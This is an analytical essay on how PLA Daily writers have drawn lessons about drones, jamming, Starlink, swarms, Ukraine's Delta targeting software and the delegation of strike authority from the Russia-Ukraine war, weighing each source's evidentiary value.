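# What the PLA Daily has concluded from drones and AI in the Russia-Ukraine war

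## What is the PLA Daily, and what can its articles show?

The PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao* in Chinese) is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and is chaired by Xi Jinping. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, its writers have used the war as evidence about how drones, satellites, jamming and artificial intelligence affect combat.

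Analysts outside China rely on these articles partly because they lack better sources. Sugiura, who wrote *The Lessons of the Russo-Ukrainian War for the Chinese People’s Liberation Army* for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), knows of no official PLA document that assesses the war as a whole. The remaining sources are commentaries in the PLA Daily, remarks by senior officers and the work of PLA researchers.

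### Who owns it and who writes it

The paper first appeared on 1 January 1956. Its publisher is the Commission's Political Work Department, which runs the Party's political education inside the armed forces. East View's *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily) Digital Archive* describes the contents as a mix of reporting, editorials, official statements and military commentary.

When Xi visited the PLA Daily's offices on 25 December 2015, he instructed that the military's newspaper must bear the Party's surname, meaning that it belongs to the Party. Cao, Luan and Li (2015) reported this for the state news agency Xinhua in *坚持军报姓党坚持强军为本坚持创新为要*. Lim (2026), who has counted themes across more than 145,000 of the paper's articles, writes in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that it prints nothing without institutional authorization.

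Authorization covers very different kinds of writing, though. Staff reporters and Xinhua supply news, such as what a leader said or what a unit did in training. A report of a speech by Xi is a record of policy. The theory pages, such as Military Forum, carry arguments about how future wars will go and how the PLA should prepare for them. On the pages about foreign militaries, writers describe what other armed forces are doing, usually considering what China might learn from it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists one such article, on Russia's plans for military reform, in its collection of Chinese texts. The writer, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, openly names Russia's failings: poor battlefield awareness, weapons with too little automation, and too few soldiers.

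Military Forum is often less direct about the war. Sugiura cites commentaries from July and September 2024 that stress informatization and intelligentization, but says only that observers believe the writers had Ukraine in mind. Searching for the word "Ukraine" will therefore miss some of the paper's coverage of the war, but counting every article on future warfare would include some that aren't about it.

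*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues for the American research organization RAND, found that between January 2024 and July 2025 the PLA Daily ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The articles' writers came from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, from a heavy combined-arms brigade, from a provincial military district, and from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. The newspaper therefore carries the views of people who operate weapons as well as people who theorize about them, and it is worth checking which group a writer belongs to.

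### Informatized and intelligentized warfare

PLA writers describe modernization as three overlapping stages. According to Wang and colleagues, mechanization means acquiring modern weapons that match other major militaries' in number and quality. Informatization means connecting those weapons and collecting digital data from them. Intelligentization follows because the connected weapons produce more data than people can handle. It means using AI to sort the data, automate some of the weapons and speed up decisions.

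Informatized warfare ("informationized" in official translations) is war in which networks, sensors and precision weapons decide the outcome. According to the PLA textbooks that Sugiura summarizes, a side needs superior information before it can control the air or the sea, and each side fights as a "system of systems". The aim is more to find and break the points that hold the enemy's forces together, such as command centres, energy facilities and transport networks, than to destroy those forces one by one.

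Intelligentized warfare is the expected next stage, in which militaries build AI into weapons, command and logistics. In a typical kill chain, a reconnaissance drone might spot a vehicle, an analyst identifies it, an officer picks a weapon, a gun fires, and the drone checks the result. An informatized force uses a network to carry data quickly from each person to the next, while in an intelligentized force, software also does part of the identifying and choosing, and may direct several drones at once.

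In November 2018 the PLA Daily published one definition of intelligent war, by Li Minghai, an associate professor at the PLA National Defense University. He described it as integrated warfare that uses intelligent weapons and matching methods, relies on networks of connected devices, and extends from land, sea, air and space into the electromagnetic, cyber and "intellectual" domains. Masaaki Yatsuzuka of NIDS (2019) quotes the definition in *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare*. Pang Hongliang, another scholar at the same university, used nearly the same words in a book that year, which suggests that the newspaper was repeating the university's terminology.

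Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, read 52 articles that six Chinese outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Three quarters of the articles came from the PLA Daily and another military paper, *China Defense News*. Most of the writers never explicitly defined "intelligentized warfare," and they disagreed on basic matters, including whether machines would one day completely replace human commanders. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet settled what intelligentized warfare was.

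### When the term became official

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, writes in *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that intelligentization became a major priority in 2020, when Xi set it out for the PLA. ISW's source is Wang and colleagues, who date only Xi's summary of modernization as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization" to that year. Sugiura places Xi's use of that formula at a Politburo study session in July 2020. The Party's Central Committee followed in November with proposals for a "mechanized, informationized and smart military", as translated in People's Daily Online's *China to accelerate modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020).

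The word had entered official language earlier. On 18 October 2017, in his report to the 19th Party Congress, Xi called on the PLA to speed up the development of an "intelligent military", or, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan translate the phrase, of "military intelligentization". Party congresses meet once every five years, and their reports set policy for the period. Xi was not the first to use the term. Some months before the congress, The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* quoted Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, as saying that the world was "entering the era of intelligentization".

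In July 2019, China's State Council Information Office published the defence white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), which contains the sentence that analysts quote most: "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese word is *zhinenghua*, as the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* points out, so "intelligent" and "intelligentized" translate the same term. The previous white paper, in 2015, had applied the idea to weapons but not to war as a whole.

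So 2017 is the better date for the Party's adoption of the goal, and 2019 for its appearance in a defence white paper as a coming form of war. If anything, this correction puts the PLA's commitment three years earlier, so ISW's larger point that the commitment came before the invasion of Ukraine still holds.

The PLA's commitment to this goal does not yet amount to a doctrine. The 2019 white paper admitted that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization". In the war's fourth year, Sugiura found that the PLA had not named intelligentized warfare as a doctrine to replace its existing one, "informationized local wars". PLA Daily commentators had used the term "intelligentized warfare" more prominently since the invasion, but some hedged by writing "informatized and intelligentized warfare".

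### What the PLA believed before February 2022

In August 2020 the PLA National Defense University published a revised *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook of some 450 pages. Its authors called intelligentization a "new military revolution" and urged the PLA to develop intelligent, unmanned systems, as ISW reports. (The English version on offer from the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words* series, a US Air Force project, came out of an automated translation engine, so not much should hang on the exact English wording.)

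Analysts differ on how much authority the book carries. ISW calls it a doctrinal document. In China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021), Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, classes it as teaching material for officers of senior colonel rank and above, not doctrine as such, though its writers probably had access to classified strategy. Wuthnow compared it with the 2017 edition and found that most of the chapters on individual services now listed intelligentization as a requirement, but he did not find a fundamental rethinking. The book refers to the "intelligentized features of informationized local wars", which places intelligentization within the older concept of informationized war.

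China was already developing drone swarms, in which drones coordinate through software instead of each having its own pilot. According to ISW, the earliest known patent application for swarming technology from a PLA-affiliated body dates from 2009. Chinese developers showed a swarm of 67 drones at the Zhuhai air show in 2016, and a state-owned electronics group flew 119 fixed-wing drones together in 2017, as Yatsuzuka records. By 2020 the PLA was discussing how one command post could direct dozens of drones at once, and in 2021 it identified swarming as a field where China might overtake the United States despite lagging in drones overall. This is good evidence that China was interested in swarms and spending money on them, but patents and demonstration flights don't show whether a swarm would stay coordinated under jamming and fire.

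The other pre-war investment went into large reconnaissance and strike drones. According to Aita's *Future Air Battles Envisioned by China*, another NIDS study, Chinese makers unveiled prototypes of the Wing Loong series at Zhuhai in 2004 and of the Cai Hong series (the "CH" in CH-4) in 2006. They later improved both to fly reconnaissance and strike missions by satellite link, sold them mainly in the Middle East and Africa, and supplied them to the PLA. ISW notes that the PLA's fixed-wing drones resemble the American MQ-9 Reaper, and that PLA commentators often cite US operations as examples of effective unmanned combat. These drones are expensive and designed to fly far, stay up for a long time and return to base.

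Ideas about how to use them came more slowly. In 2005 two writers at the air force's Command College listed drones among the weapons of future air and space operations, in the journal *China Military Science*. Yet the 2009 textbook on building the air force does not mention drones in explaining the service's strategy, and Aita infers that the PLA had no concrete concept for them at that point. The pre-war priorities that ISW describes do not include the small, cheap drones that later became common at the front in Ukraine, and ISW argues that these older priorities now skew what the PLA learns from the war.

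### What an article can and cannot show

According to Lim, the newspaper's contents are evidence of what the PLA has committed itself to in public, but they cannot show what individual officers privately think. A single commentary shows that someone with authority allowed an argument to be published. The same argument from different units and academies over several years is stronger evidence of a public commitment, since the PLA has had many chances to drop it.

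Officers' private beliefs are especially hard to infer from their articles now. Xi has expelled more than 100 senior officials from the PLA since 2022, by ISW's count, so an officer who publishes under his own name has a strong reason to stay close to existing policy. Readers can't tell from the article whether he also agrees with it.

A commentary also does not establish what the PLA's doctrine is or what it is buying. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that ideas in such outlets may not represent official policy. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that research in the PLA's academic journals may not match what units do. Determining whether the PLA has acted on a lesson requires evidence from contracts, production figures, new units or exercises.

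A topic's absence from the PLA Daily is also weak evidence that the PLA hasn't studied it. The PLA very likely writes classified assessments of the war, and it may have studied topics that it prefers not to discuss publicly.

Aita finds that PLA Daily articles often use vague language and avoid specific terms, which makes it hard to extract explicit lessons about Ukraine. Aita's remedy is to read the articles against a detailed knowledge of the war and use Western arguments to fill in what is missing. This may be the only way to learn much from them, but an analyst who fills in a vague sentence with a Western lesson may then mistakenly credit the PLA with having learned it.

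Where a claim appeared therefore matters a good deal, as three items that ISW cites on closely related subjects show. On 25 March 2026 the PLA Daily argued in a commentary, drawing on Ukraine and the Middle East, that AI-driven swarms would be the next stage of unmanned combat. This is an authorized opinion about the future. The same day the state broadcaster CCTV released footage of a PLA swarm system called Atlas and announced that one launcher could deploy 48 drones and one command system could coordinate 96. The footage is evidence that the hardware exists, while the numbers are the state's own advertising, and neither shows how many systems the PLA has bought. In February 2025, staff of two PLA universities had published a paper in the journal *Ordnance Industry Automation* on flying drones from ships during an amphibious landing, with swarms providing fire support. The paper was a technical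 proposal to other specialists, and its publication doesn't show that anyone adopted it.

The summary "the PLA says swarms are the future" would make the three look like one finding supported by three sources. A page's address is also a poor guide to who made the argument. ISW's endnote for the PLA Daily commentary leads to a page on CCTV's website, and Xinhua and other outlets also reprint the newspaper's articles.

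## What have its writers learned from drones, satellites and jamming in Ukraine?

### Starlink in 2022

According to CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space*, Russia knocked tens of thousands of satellite modems offline across Ukraine and Central Europe hours before its tanks crossed the border on 24 February 2022. Two days later, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX. By May, Fedorov was saying that all of Ukraine's critical infrastructure used Starlink (Barrett, 2022, *China’s military researchers are thinking of ways to take down Elon Musk’s Starlink network*).

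That month China Military Online, the website that carries the PLA Daily's articles along with other material, published a commentary on Starlink. *Chinese military deeply alarmed over Starlink's dual-use capabilities* (2022), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports the commentary's warning that SpaceX's plan to expand from 12,000 satellites to 42,000 should put the world "on high alert". The EurAsian Times adds that the commentary listed Starlink's dealings with the US military since 2019, including a data transmission test by the US Air Force on 31 March 2022. The commentary may never have run in the printed newspaper, so it is safest to attribute it to the website. It mostly complained about American power in orbit, and a PLA drone unit could not have learned much from it.

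Chinese researchers writing elsewhere drew more practical conclusions. The study behind Barrett's headline, which the South China Morning Post had reported, looked at ways to disable Starlink. *Starlink Militarization*, a paper by researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology that appears in translation from CSIS, recommended that China track Starlink closely and fund its own alternatives. In *Evolving Forms of War* (2023), published in the journal *China Security Studies*, Zhao Xiaozhuo of the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that Russia had left the satellites alone because there were thousands of them, too many to destroy, and because an attack would have amounted to war with the United States and extended the fighting into space.

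Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, also covered commercial satellite pictures. Chen Yang wrote there that American intelligence agencies worked with nearly a hundred satellite companies and obtained battlefield images from more than 200 commercial satellites. Military satellites usually concentrate on airfields, bases and headquarters, but there were enough commercial ones to cover ordinary roads, bridges and buildings too. Algorithms picked out the images for analysts to examine. Some companies' satellites also detected radio signals, which helped to locate Russian jammers.

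### January 2023: Russia's army as a warning

Dai Xunxun is the Academy of Military Sciences researcher who named Russia's failings so openly. His article, which CSIS translated as *Russia Announces New Plans for Military Reform*, ran on 12 January 2023, after Russia's defence ministry had announced a round of reforms. It discusses drones in only a few lines.

Dai mainly criticizes the Russian military's organization and numbers. The battalion tactical groups that led the invasion could not sustain themselves in combat. The air force flew too few sorties and coordinated poorly with ground troops. A lean standing army could not meet the demands of a long war of attrition, so Russia planned to turn brigades back into larger divisions and expand its forces to 1.5 million.

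Technology comes near the end. Dai writes that Russia's weakness in "information-related combat capabilities" left its troops fighting with the traditional tactics of mechanized warfare. He then lists what Russia meant to do about it:

- give units below battalion level terminals for an automated command system, along with new digital radios
- bring AI into its combat systems
- issue drones to squads and platoons, and connect them to a single reconnaissance network
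- develop more strategic drones, more drones that both scout and strike, and more loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it

Dai discusses the automation of command, although CSIS's summary says he criticizes the automation of Russia's weapons. He complains that small units were not getting information and orders quickly enough, which is a problem of informatized warfare. He describes drones mainly as scouts for those units and does not mention jamming, FPV drones or Starlink.

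*As Russia's Military Stumbles in Ukraine, Chinese Strategists Are Taking Notes* (The Diplomat, 2023) calls the article unusually blunt and raises the possibility that the PLA's ground forces were using it to lobby for money and troops. It quotes the article's line that the land battlefield is still the key to the outcome of a war. But Dai presents this as something the conflict has made Russia recognize, and he works for a research academy that serves the whole PLA. His bluntness was also fairly safe politically, because the Russian ministry had itself proposed reforms to address these weaknesses.

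Seven weeks later Zhao, Dai's colleague at the academy, put much more weight on cheap weapons. He pointed out that many drones costing a few thousand dollars had destroyed tanks worth hundreds of thousands or millions, and that both sides were converting commercial drones for reconnaissance, artillery correction and strikes. His essay did not run in the PLA Daily, but it shows that PLA researchers had noticed this cost advantage by early 2023.

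### 12 March 2026: unmanned forces and Rubikon

Wang and colleagues found that PLA Daily kept publishing on AI and the kill chain in the years between. On 12 March 2026 it ran several commentaries on how foreign militaries were building unmanned forces. ISW describes these in detail but cites a single web page for all of them, so they probably appeared together.

One commentary called the development of such forces an "inevitable trend" of modern warfare. ISW takes this as a hint that the PLA is considering an organization of its own. That is plausible, but the writer could have said this without knowing of any plan.

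Another commentator praised Russia's Rubikon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies. Russia set it up under the defence ministry in 2024–25, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) ranks this among the Russian military's most important steps of those years. The commentator credited Rubikon with battlefield successes and with "cyclical interaction", meaning that front-line units and the people who develop new forces keep learning from each other. This lesson is useful because a drone may stop working within months if the enemy finds a way to jam it. But according to ISW, the commentator left out the low-cost, attritable drones that Rubikon uses for its strikes.

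Rubikon may also be harder to copy than the praise suggests. In *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* (2026), Dowling describes Russia's attempt to create more of these elite units under a centralized command, while the "kill zone" around the front has widened to as much as 25 kilometres from the line of contact. The title indicates that Dowling thinks the attempt has exposed the limits of centralization.

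Another commentary in the package argued that unmanned warfare "does not necessarily reduce" the material costs of war, citing the multimillion-dollar drones that the United States has deployed, with examples from Iraq and Afghanistan. This is true in general, since an army can spend a great deal on advanced drones, or on cheap ones if it loses thousands of them. But the American examples are a poor guide to Ukraine, because the insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had little that could jam or shoot down a large drone, and a Ukrainian or Russian commander can't assume the same of the enemy.

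### 25 March 2026: from jamming to swarms

Thirteen days later, PLA Daily published its forecast about AI-driven swarms. According to ISW, it argued that electronic warfare has spread so widely in Ukraine that it limits what drones can do, and that operators who depend too much on satellite communications to fly their drones risk disruption. It predicted that advances in AI will let drones overcome these obstacles and operate in swarms, which will make them more effective.

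Whether that follows depends on how jamming works. An ordinary FPV drone uses two radio links, one to receive the pilot's commands and the other to send back the camera's picture. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies and succeeds if the noise is sufficiently stronger than the real signal at the receiver.

A jammer is usually closer to the drone than the pilot is, which gives it an advantage because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose a pilot with a 1-watt transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone, and a 10-watt jammer is 500 metres from it. The jammer is ten times as powerful and twenty times as close, so in open air its signal arrives 10 × 20² = 4,000 times as strong. Pilots can change frequency or relay their commands through a second drone, but the last few hundred metres remain the hardest, because the drone is flying towards the jammer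 and is often so low that hills or buildings block the pilot's signal.

Fibre-optic control replaces the drone's radio link with a very thin glass fibre, which unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies and carries commands and video as pulses of light. Radio jamming can't disrupt this link, and the enemy can't find the pilot by tracing radio transmissions. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, the fibre can snag or break, and the drone can fly no further than the fibre reaches.

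A drone with onboard guidance still uses a radio link but depends on it less. In the simplest version, the pilot flies the drone close enough to see a target and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then finds the marked object in each new camera frame and steers towards it, so the drone can still hit the target if a jammer then cuts the link. The software may lose the target in smoke or follow the wrong object. A drone that loses its link long before it reaches a target needs much more capable software that can navigate without satellite positioning and recognize targets by itself.

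### Does the conclusion follow?

The March writers were right about jamming, but jamming alone is a reason to want drones that can work without a radio link, not a reason to build swarms. Drones controlled by cable already do this cheaply and without AI. Simple onboard guidance uses image-recognition software, but it works on a single drone attacking alone.

The point about satellites gives even less support. ISW suggests the writers may have been thinking of Russia's trouble flying long-range drones after it lost access to Starlink on 1 February 2026. If so, Russia's mistake was to depend on a service that an American company controls. A country could also avoid that dependence by launching its own satellites, as the National University of Defense Technology researchers had recommended.

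Swarming also adds radio links that can be jammed, since the drones must exchange messages to divide up targets. These links are harder to jam because they are short. If each drone in the example above has a 1-watt transmitter, a message from a neighbour 100 metres away arrives two and a half times as strong as the noise from the jammer 500 metres away. But when the drone is 100 metres from the jammer, the noise is ten times as strong as the message. To survive this, a swarm must be able to carry on when its drones lose contact with each other.

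Manpower and range provide a better argument for swarms. Each drone controlled by cable still needs its own pilot, so flying a thousand at once takes a thousand pilots. Cable is also of little use for long-range attack. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and ISW assesses that the PLA likely intends to use swarms to overwhelm air defences in Taiwan or at American bases in the region. Autonomy may well be worth the money for that. But this argument is based on China's war plans, and the war in Ukraine has so far provided little evidence for it. Both armies there have experimented with swarms but still rely mainly on piloted FPV drones.

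### What the paper published later in 2026

Articles from the second half of the year fill some of these gaps. On 8 July Zhou Lixing, Guo Zhi and Li Bo wrote that FPV drones were hunting heavy armour in Ukraine in large numbers. A defender facing cheap drones, they wrote, must either fire an expensive missile at each one or let it through to an important target. Cheap drones were one of six lines of development they predicted, which also included faster drones, stealthier ones and ones that stay aloft for months.

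Cost was central by 29 October. Writing in the Military Forum pages that day, Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng called for low-cost, expendable unmanned weapons made in quantity. They recommended using commercial technology, modular assembly and 3D printing, and leaving out unnecessary features. They also wanted commanders to accept losses to break through enemy defences. On 26 November Li Zuohu and Wang Kui argued in the same pages that small unmanned systems had overturned the belief that size determines fighting power. They proposed judging a system by how accurately it completes its task, how often it survives and how much it uses up, rather than by its tonnage and total firepower. Their article names no particular war, so it is better evidence of what the PLA now favours than of what it learned from Ukraine.

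Satellite links are hard to give up, even when AI can fly the drone. Zhang Xiaoxue and Chen Zhihua opened their article of 7 October with foreign media reports that in June a Russian Geran-4 reconnaissance drone had located Ukrainian fighter jets at an airfield and guided a strike on them within tens of seconds. They wrote that AI frees such drones from live remote control, since they can plan routes and classify targets themselves. But they also praised fast, encrypted satellite links for sending intelligence home from far out at sea. If someone elsewhere is to fire the weapon, the drone still has to send them what it sees.

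In a 2 November article on Ukrainian drone forces, Wang Dongyang of the Academy of Military Sciences writes that Ukraine is adapting to a difficult electromagnetic environment by rushing fibre-optic control and terminal guidance to the front. He cites a Ukrainian figure that the defence ministry added 413 unmanned systems to its approved list in the first half of 2026. The PLA Daily has therefore told its readers about fibre-optic cable, a cheap way to counter jamming, but Wang doesn't discuss whether it weakens the case for swarms.

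Wang's main example is an exercise, Combined Resolve 26-07, in which a Ukrainian drone unit opposed a US armoured brigade. Citing an American publication, he reports that the drones at first caused about 70 percent of the brigade's losses, and less than 30 percent after the Americans changed how they operated. Wang uses the exercise to show how capable Ukraine's drone forces have become. The drop also suggests that ground troops can adapt to drones fairly quickly, although a smaller share of the losses does not necessarily mean that the drones destroyed less.

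### Is Ukraine a transitional stage?

In June 2026 ISW concluded that the 25 March article treated the mass use of cheap FPV drones as a "temporary and imperfect stage" in unmanned warfare. That idea naturally appeals to a military that was investing in swarms before the invasion. But the phrase is ISW's, not the PLA Daily's. ISW inferred the view from the article's argument that AI will overcome jamming and swarms will come next, which implies that today's piloted drones belong to a period that will end. The closest parallel in the paper's later articles is a heading by Zhou and colleagues about an evolution from "wolf pack" to "swarm", by which they mean that no single drone leads the group and the rest can carry on when one is lost.

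ISW's phrase also combines two predictions. The first is that armies will stop using a pilot for every drone, which the PLA Daily's writers clearly expect. The second is that something more sophisticated will replace cheap, expendable drones. The articles published since June suggest otherwise, at least for swarms. Wang Jun and Yan treat cheap, expendable drones as the hardware for a swarm, with software added to them.

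Ukraine's plans give the prediction about pilots some support. According to Wang Dongyang, Ukraine's next priority is autonomous coordination in swarms. It wants machine vision and AI on most of its front-line drones, so that a few operators can direct many at once. But these plans are much weaker evidence than a swarm that has worked in combat, and Wang doesn't report any such swarm.

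## What have its writers said about AI targeting and who decides to strike?

### Delta, from sighting to strike

Drone crews sometimes need permission to attack a target they have found, and in 2026 several PLA Daily writers discussed who should give it and how long that should take. One of their examples was Delta, the battlefield software Ukrainian units use to share positions and targets.

When a crew without a shared system spots a truck parked behind a tree line, it radios a description to its headquarters, which calls another headquarters, and so on until the report reaches someone with a weapon in range. With Delta, the crew marks the truck on a digital map, and other units with access see the mark almost at once. A unit with a drone or gun in range claims the target and fires. The first crew watches the result and updates the map so that no one fires again at a truck that has already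 been destroyed.

Ukraine is also building more AI into Delta, according to the Ukrainian site iPress. Software can pick out likely vehicles in hours of drone video faster than a tired analyst can. But Ukrainian commanders, not Delta, determine who may approve a strike by deciding how much authority to delegate.

The delay for approval can matter more than the delay in passing on the sighting. Say the truck will stay put for ten minutes, and the nearest FPV drone is 10 kilometres away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour. The flight takes six minutes. If identifying the truck and sharing its position takes one minute, that leaves three for permission. Two headquarters that each need two minutes to answer will use up four, and the drone will arrive too late. (Crews can get round this by launching while they wait, at the price of a wasted flight when the answer is no.)

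DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes a 2 November PLA Daily article by Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the PLA's Air Force Research Institute. They wrote that front-line units act on Delta's shared data without asking for permission again, provided that the target is inside their assigned area and a commander has delegated the authority beforehand. "Time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower," they wrote. In the truck example, advance permission saves the four minutes spent waiting, while perfect software could save only the one minute spent identifying the target and sharing the data.

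On 18 May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a writer in PLA Daily's Military Forum pages listed how long armies had needed to observe, orient, decide and act: about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020, drones that both scout and strike had made the process nearly instant. These figures probably compare different tasks, since planning an air campaign takes longer than hitting one vehicle with a drone already overhead. But they show that the PLA already knew decisions were getting faster. Ukraine's Delta system later gave the newspaper's writers a wartime example of saving time by letting the unit that fires make the decision.

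Western officials also admire Delta. Dan Driscoll, the US Army Secretary, told the Senate that his service could not match it, DroneXL reports. *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Germany will adapt the software for its own forces but will not get Ukraine's combat data. A copy of Delta is less useful without that data, particularly for AI that learns to recognize vehicles from real footage. Ukraine is even less likely to share the data with China.

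Ukraine's command is less decentralized than Xu and Feng's description might suggest. Militarnyi's *DELTA Architect Artem Martynenko Becomes Drapatyi’s Deputy* (2026) reports that Ukraine made Colonel Artem Martynenko, one of Delta's architects, a deputy commander-in-chief in September 2026. iPress reports that his superior, Mykhailo Drapatyi, wants more delegation, quicker decisions and less centralization. This suggests that the software had not already brought about those changes.

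### The articles on delegation

The South China Morning Post, in its November report *Can China's top-down military adapt to speed of AI and drone warfare?*, counted at least four PLA Daily articles since 30 July on giving front-line commanders more freedom to act. DroneXL repeats the count and describes three of the articles.

In the 30 July commentary, the PLA Daily endorsed mission command, in which a superior sets the objective and the subordinate chooses the method. It called this the "basic mode of distributed operations". Dispersed units that receive no real-time orders must decide for themselves while still carrying out their superior's intent. This endorsement fits what the newspaper had published about jamming, since a unit that has lost its radio link cannot ask for permission.

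Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin published the most detailed proposal on 18 October. They wrote that rigid command in recent conflicts had forced troops to seek approval "level by level" and miss opportunities. Under their proposal, a front-line unit's authority would widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again once conditions settle. They also argued that long-range precision weapons can easily find and hit a large, fixed command post, and that a unit that already holds authority can go on fighting after its headquarters is destroyed.

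Their proposal gives a unit less freedom than mission command does, because the extra authority is temporary. It also leaves open who decides that the threat is sudden enough. If headquarters must decide, the unit still needs a working link to headquarters. If the unit decides, it has real freedom, but an officer may later have to defend that judgement to superiors who were never under fire. Software could decide, but then a faulty sensor or enemy deception could change who is allowed to shoot. A unit out of contact may also not know when its extra authority has ended.

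Shi and Zhao also set a firm limit on delegation. DroneXL reports that they wanted senior headquarters to keep control of strategy and of whole campaigns, since flexibility has "boundaries". A campaign is a set of battles fought for one larger objective, such as a landing on Taiwan. A squad hunting vehicles might therefore gain some freedom, but senior headquarters would still decide whether to attack an American base. Swarms meant to overwhelm Taiwan's air defences would probably also stay under central control, so the proposal may apply least to the weapons in which the PLA has shown the most interest. According to the article's published summary, commanders may delegate "dynamically" only while upholding centralized, unified command.

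The fourth article is harder to identify. The best candidate is a PLA Daily article of 6 September, whose author or authors argue that small combat units can independently carry out reconnaissance, conduct raids and guide fire. The subject and date fit, but DroneXL doesn't name it.

The argument had begun by 21 June, when Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao warned PLA Daily readers against taking "precise command" too literally. They wrote that better sensors and AI tempt senior officers to manage every detail, which can suppress the initiative of the units below. They also told commanders not to wait for complete information, because too much data can also obscure the situation. Xu and Feng later praised the same technology that worried Zhu and Cai, since a map that shows sergeants every nearby target can also show generals where every sergeant is.

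These articles are not equally good evidence of what the PLA wants for itself. Xu and Feng's piece, which ran on the foreign-military page, describes how Ukraine delegates without recommending it. Shi and Zhao do make a recommendation, but they wrote as individuals in an official newspaper and can't commit the PLA to it.

### Would the Party allow it?

A Communist Party committee inside each PLA unit oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. DroneXL reports that American analysts doubt the Party will let officers decide for themselves under this system. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) had made a similar criticism in March 2025, contrasting the PLA, where decisions are made from the top down, with Western militaries, where commanders have some freedom to adapt a plan as conditions change. In *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*,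 ISW adds that the PLA's culture discourages innovation and departures from high-level directives.

The PLA Daily has published at least one example that partly answers these doubts. On 28 June Li Feng reported on an air force missile regiment in the Central Theater Command that used to react slowly because battalion and company commanders controlled all the equipment and operators. The regiment's own Party committee decided to divide the force into "modules" for tasks such as low-altitude defence and ammunition supply, and to put sergeants in charge of them. One sergeant, Qin Jinchuan, had his first plan rejected because he had considered operating procedures but not concealment, emergencies or ammunition.

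So a Party committee can choose to delegate, at least in training. It also need not approve every shot, since it could agree in advance on the area, the targets and the conditions, much as Ukrainian commanders do in Xu and Feng's account. But Li's list of what the sergeants now decide for themselves covers mobilizing, moving in convoy, camouflaging positions and packing up equipment, and doesn't include firing a missile. Li's article is also a success story about one regiment, of the sort a military newspaper prints to encourage others.

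Some Western writers are less sure that Party control rules out initiative. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that experts warned at least some Chinese officers were calling for more flexibility. Dean Cheng, then at the US Institute of Peace, pointed out that Nazi Germany was highly authoritarian and still innovated when it needed to. His example shows that a dictatorship can have a flexible army, but not that China will have one. The German army had a long tradition of leaving decisions to junior officers. PLA officers would have to start using new freedoms during a purge, when it is safer to ask first than to act and get it wrong.

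### The commander and the machine

Handing a decision down to a sergeant saves time without giving it to a machine. The PLA Daily has regularly told its readers not to let machines decide, and Jaehwan Lim measured how regularly in an August 2026 study. Lim searched the full text of more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 for Chinese terms related to AI, command and Party control, and found about 57,000 that matched. He then identified themes by searching for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, without sorting the articles by hand or with an automated classifier. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander and not a machine.

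Lim found 45 articles making this assertion in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold rise. The newspaper's coverage of AI grew more slowly over the same period, from 967 articles to 2,513, or 2.6-fold. If all the articles making the assertion also count as articles on AI, their share of that coverage rose from 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent.

This supports Lim's main point that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the reassurance about commanders, but it is weaker evidence that the newspaper has become more insistent. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. That is a fairer comparison, since a writer on AI in logistics has little reason to mention who gives the order to fire, and the 3.4-fold rise is only slightly larger. The starting number is also so small that ten more articles in 2018 would have reduced the growth to 2.8-fold.

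Lim cautions that his counts measure how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way and are no substitute for reading each article closely. A slogan in the last paragraph counts as much as a whole article on the subject. The counts also don't show which war a writer had in mind or which human should decide. "The commander decides" could refer to a theater commander or to a sergeant with a missile launcher, so the rise in Lim's count is equally compatible with arguments for and against delegation.

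The writers Lim quotes distinguish a human "in the loop", who approves each action, from one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, and from a system that acts with the human "out of the loop". They allow commanders to delegate limited autonomy to machines but want them to keep the power to step in. Their main reason is responsibility, because they think only a human commander can bear the risks of war. This is hard to reconcile with the articles about time. If seconds matter, a person who must approve every strike will slow things down, and one who only watches may not have time to object.

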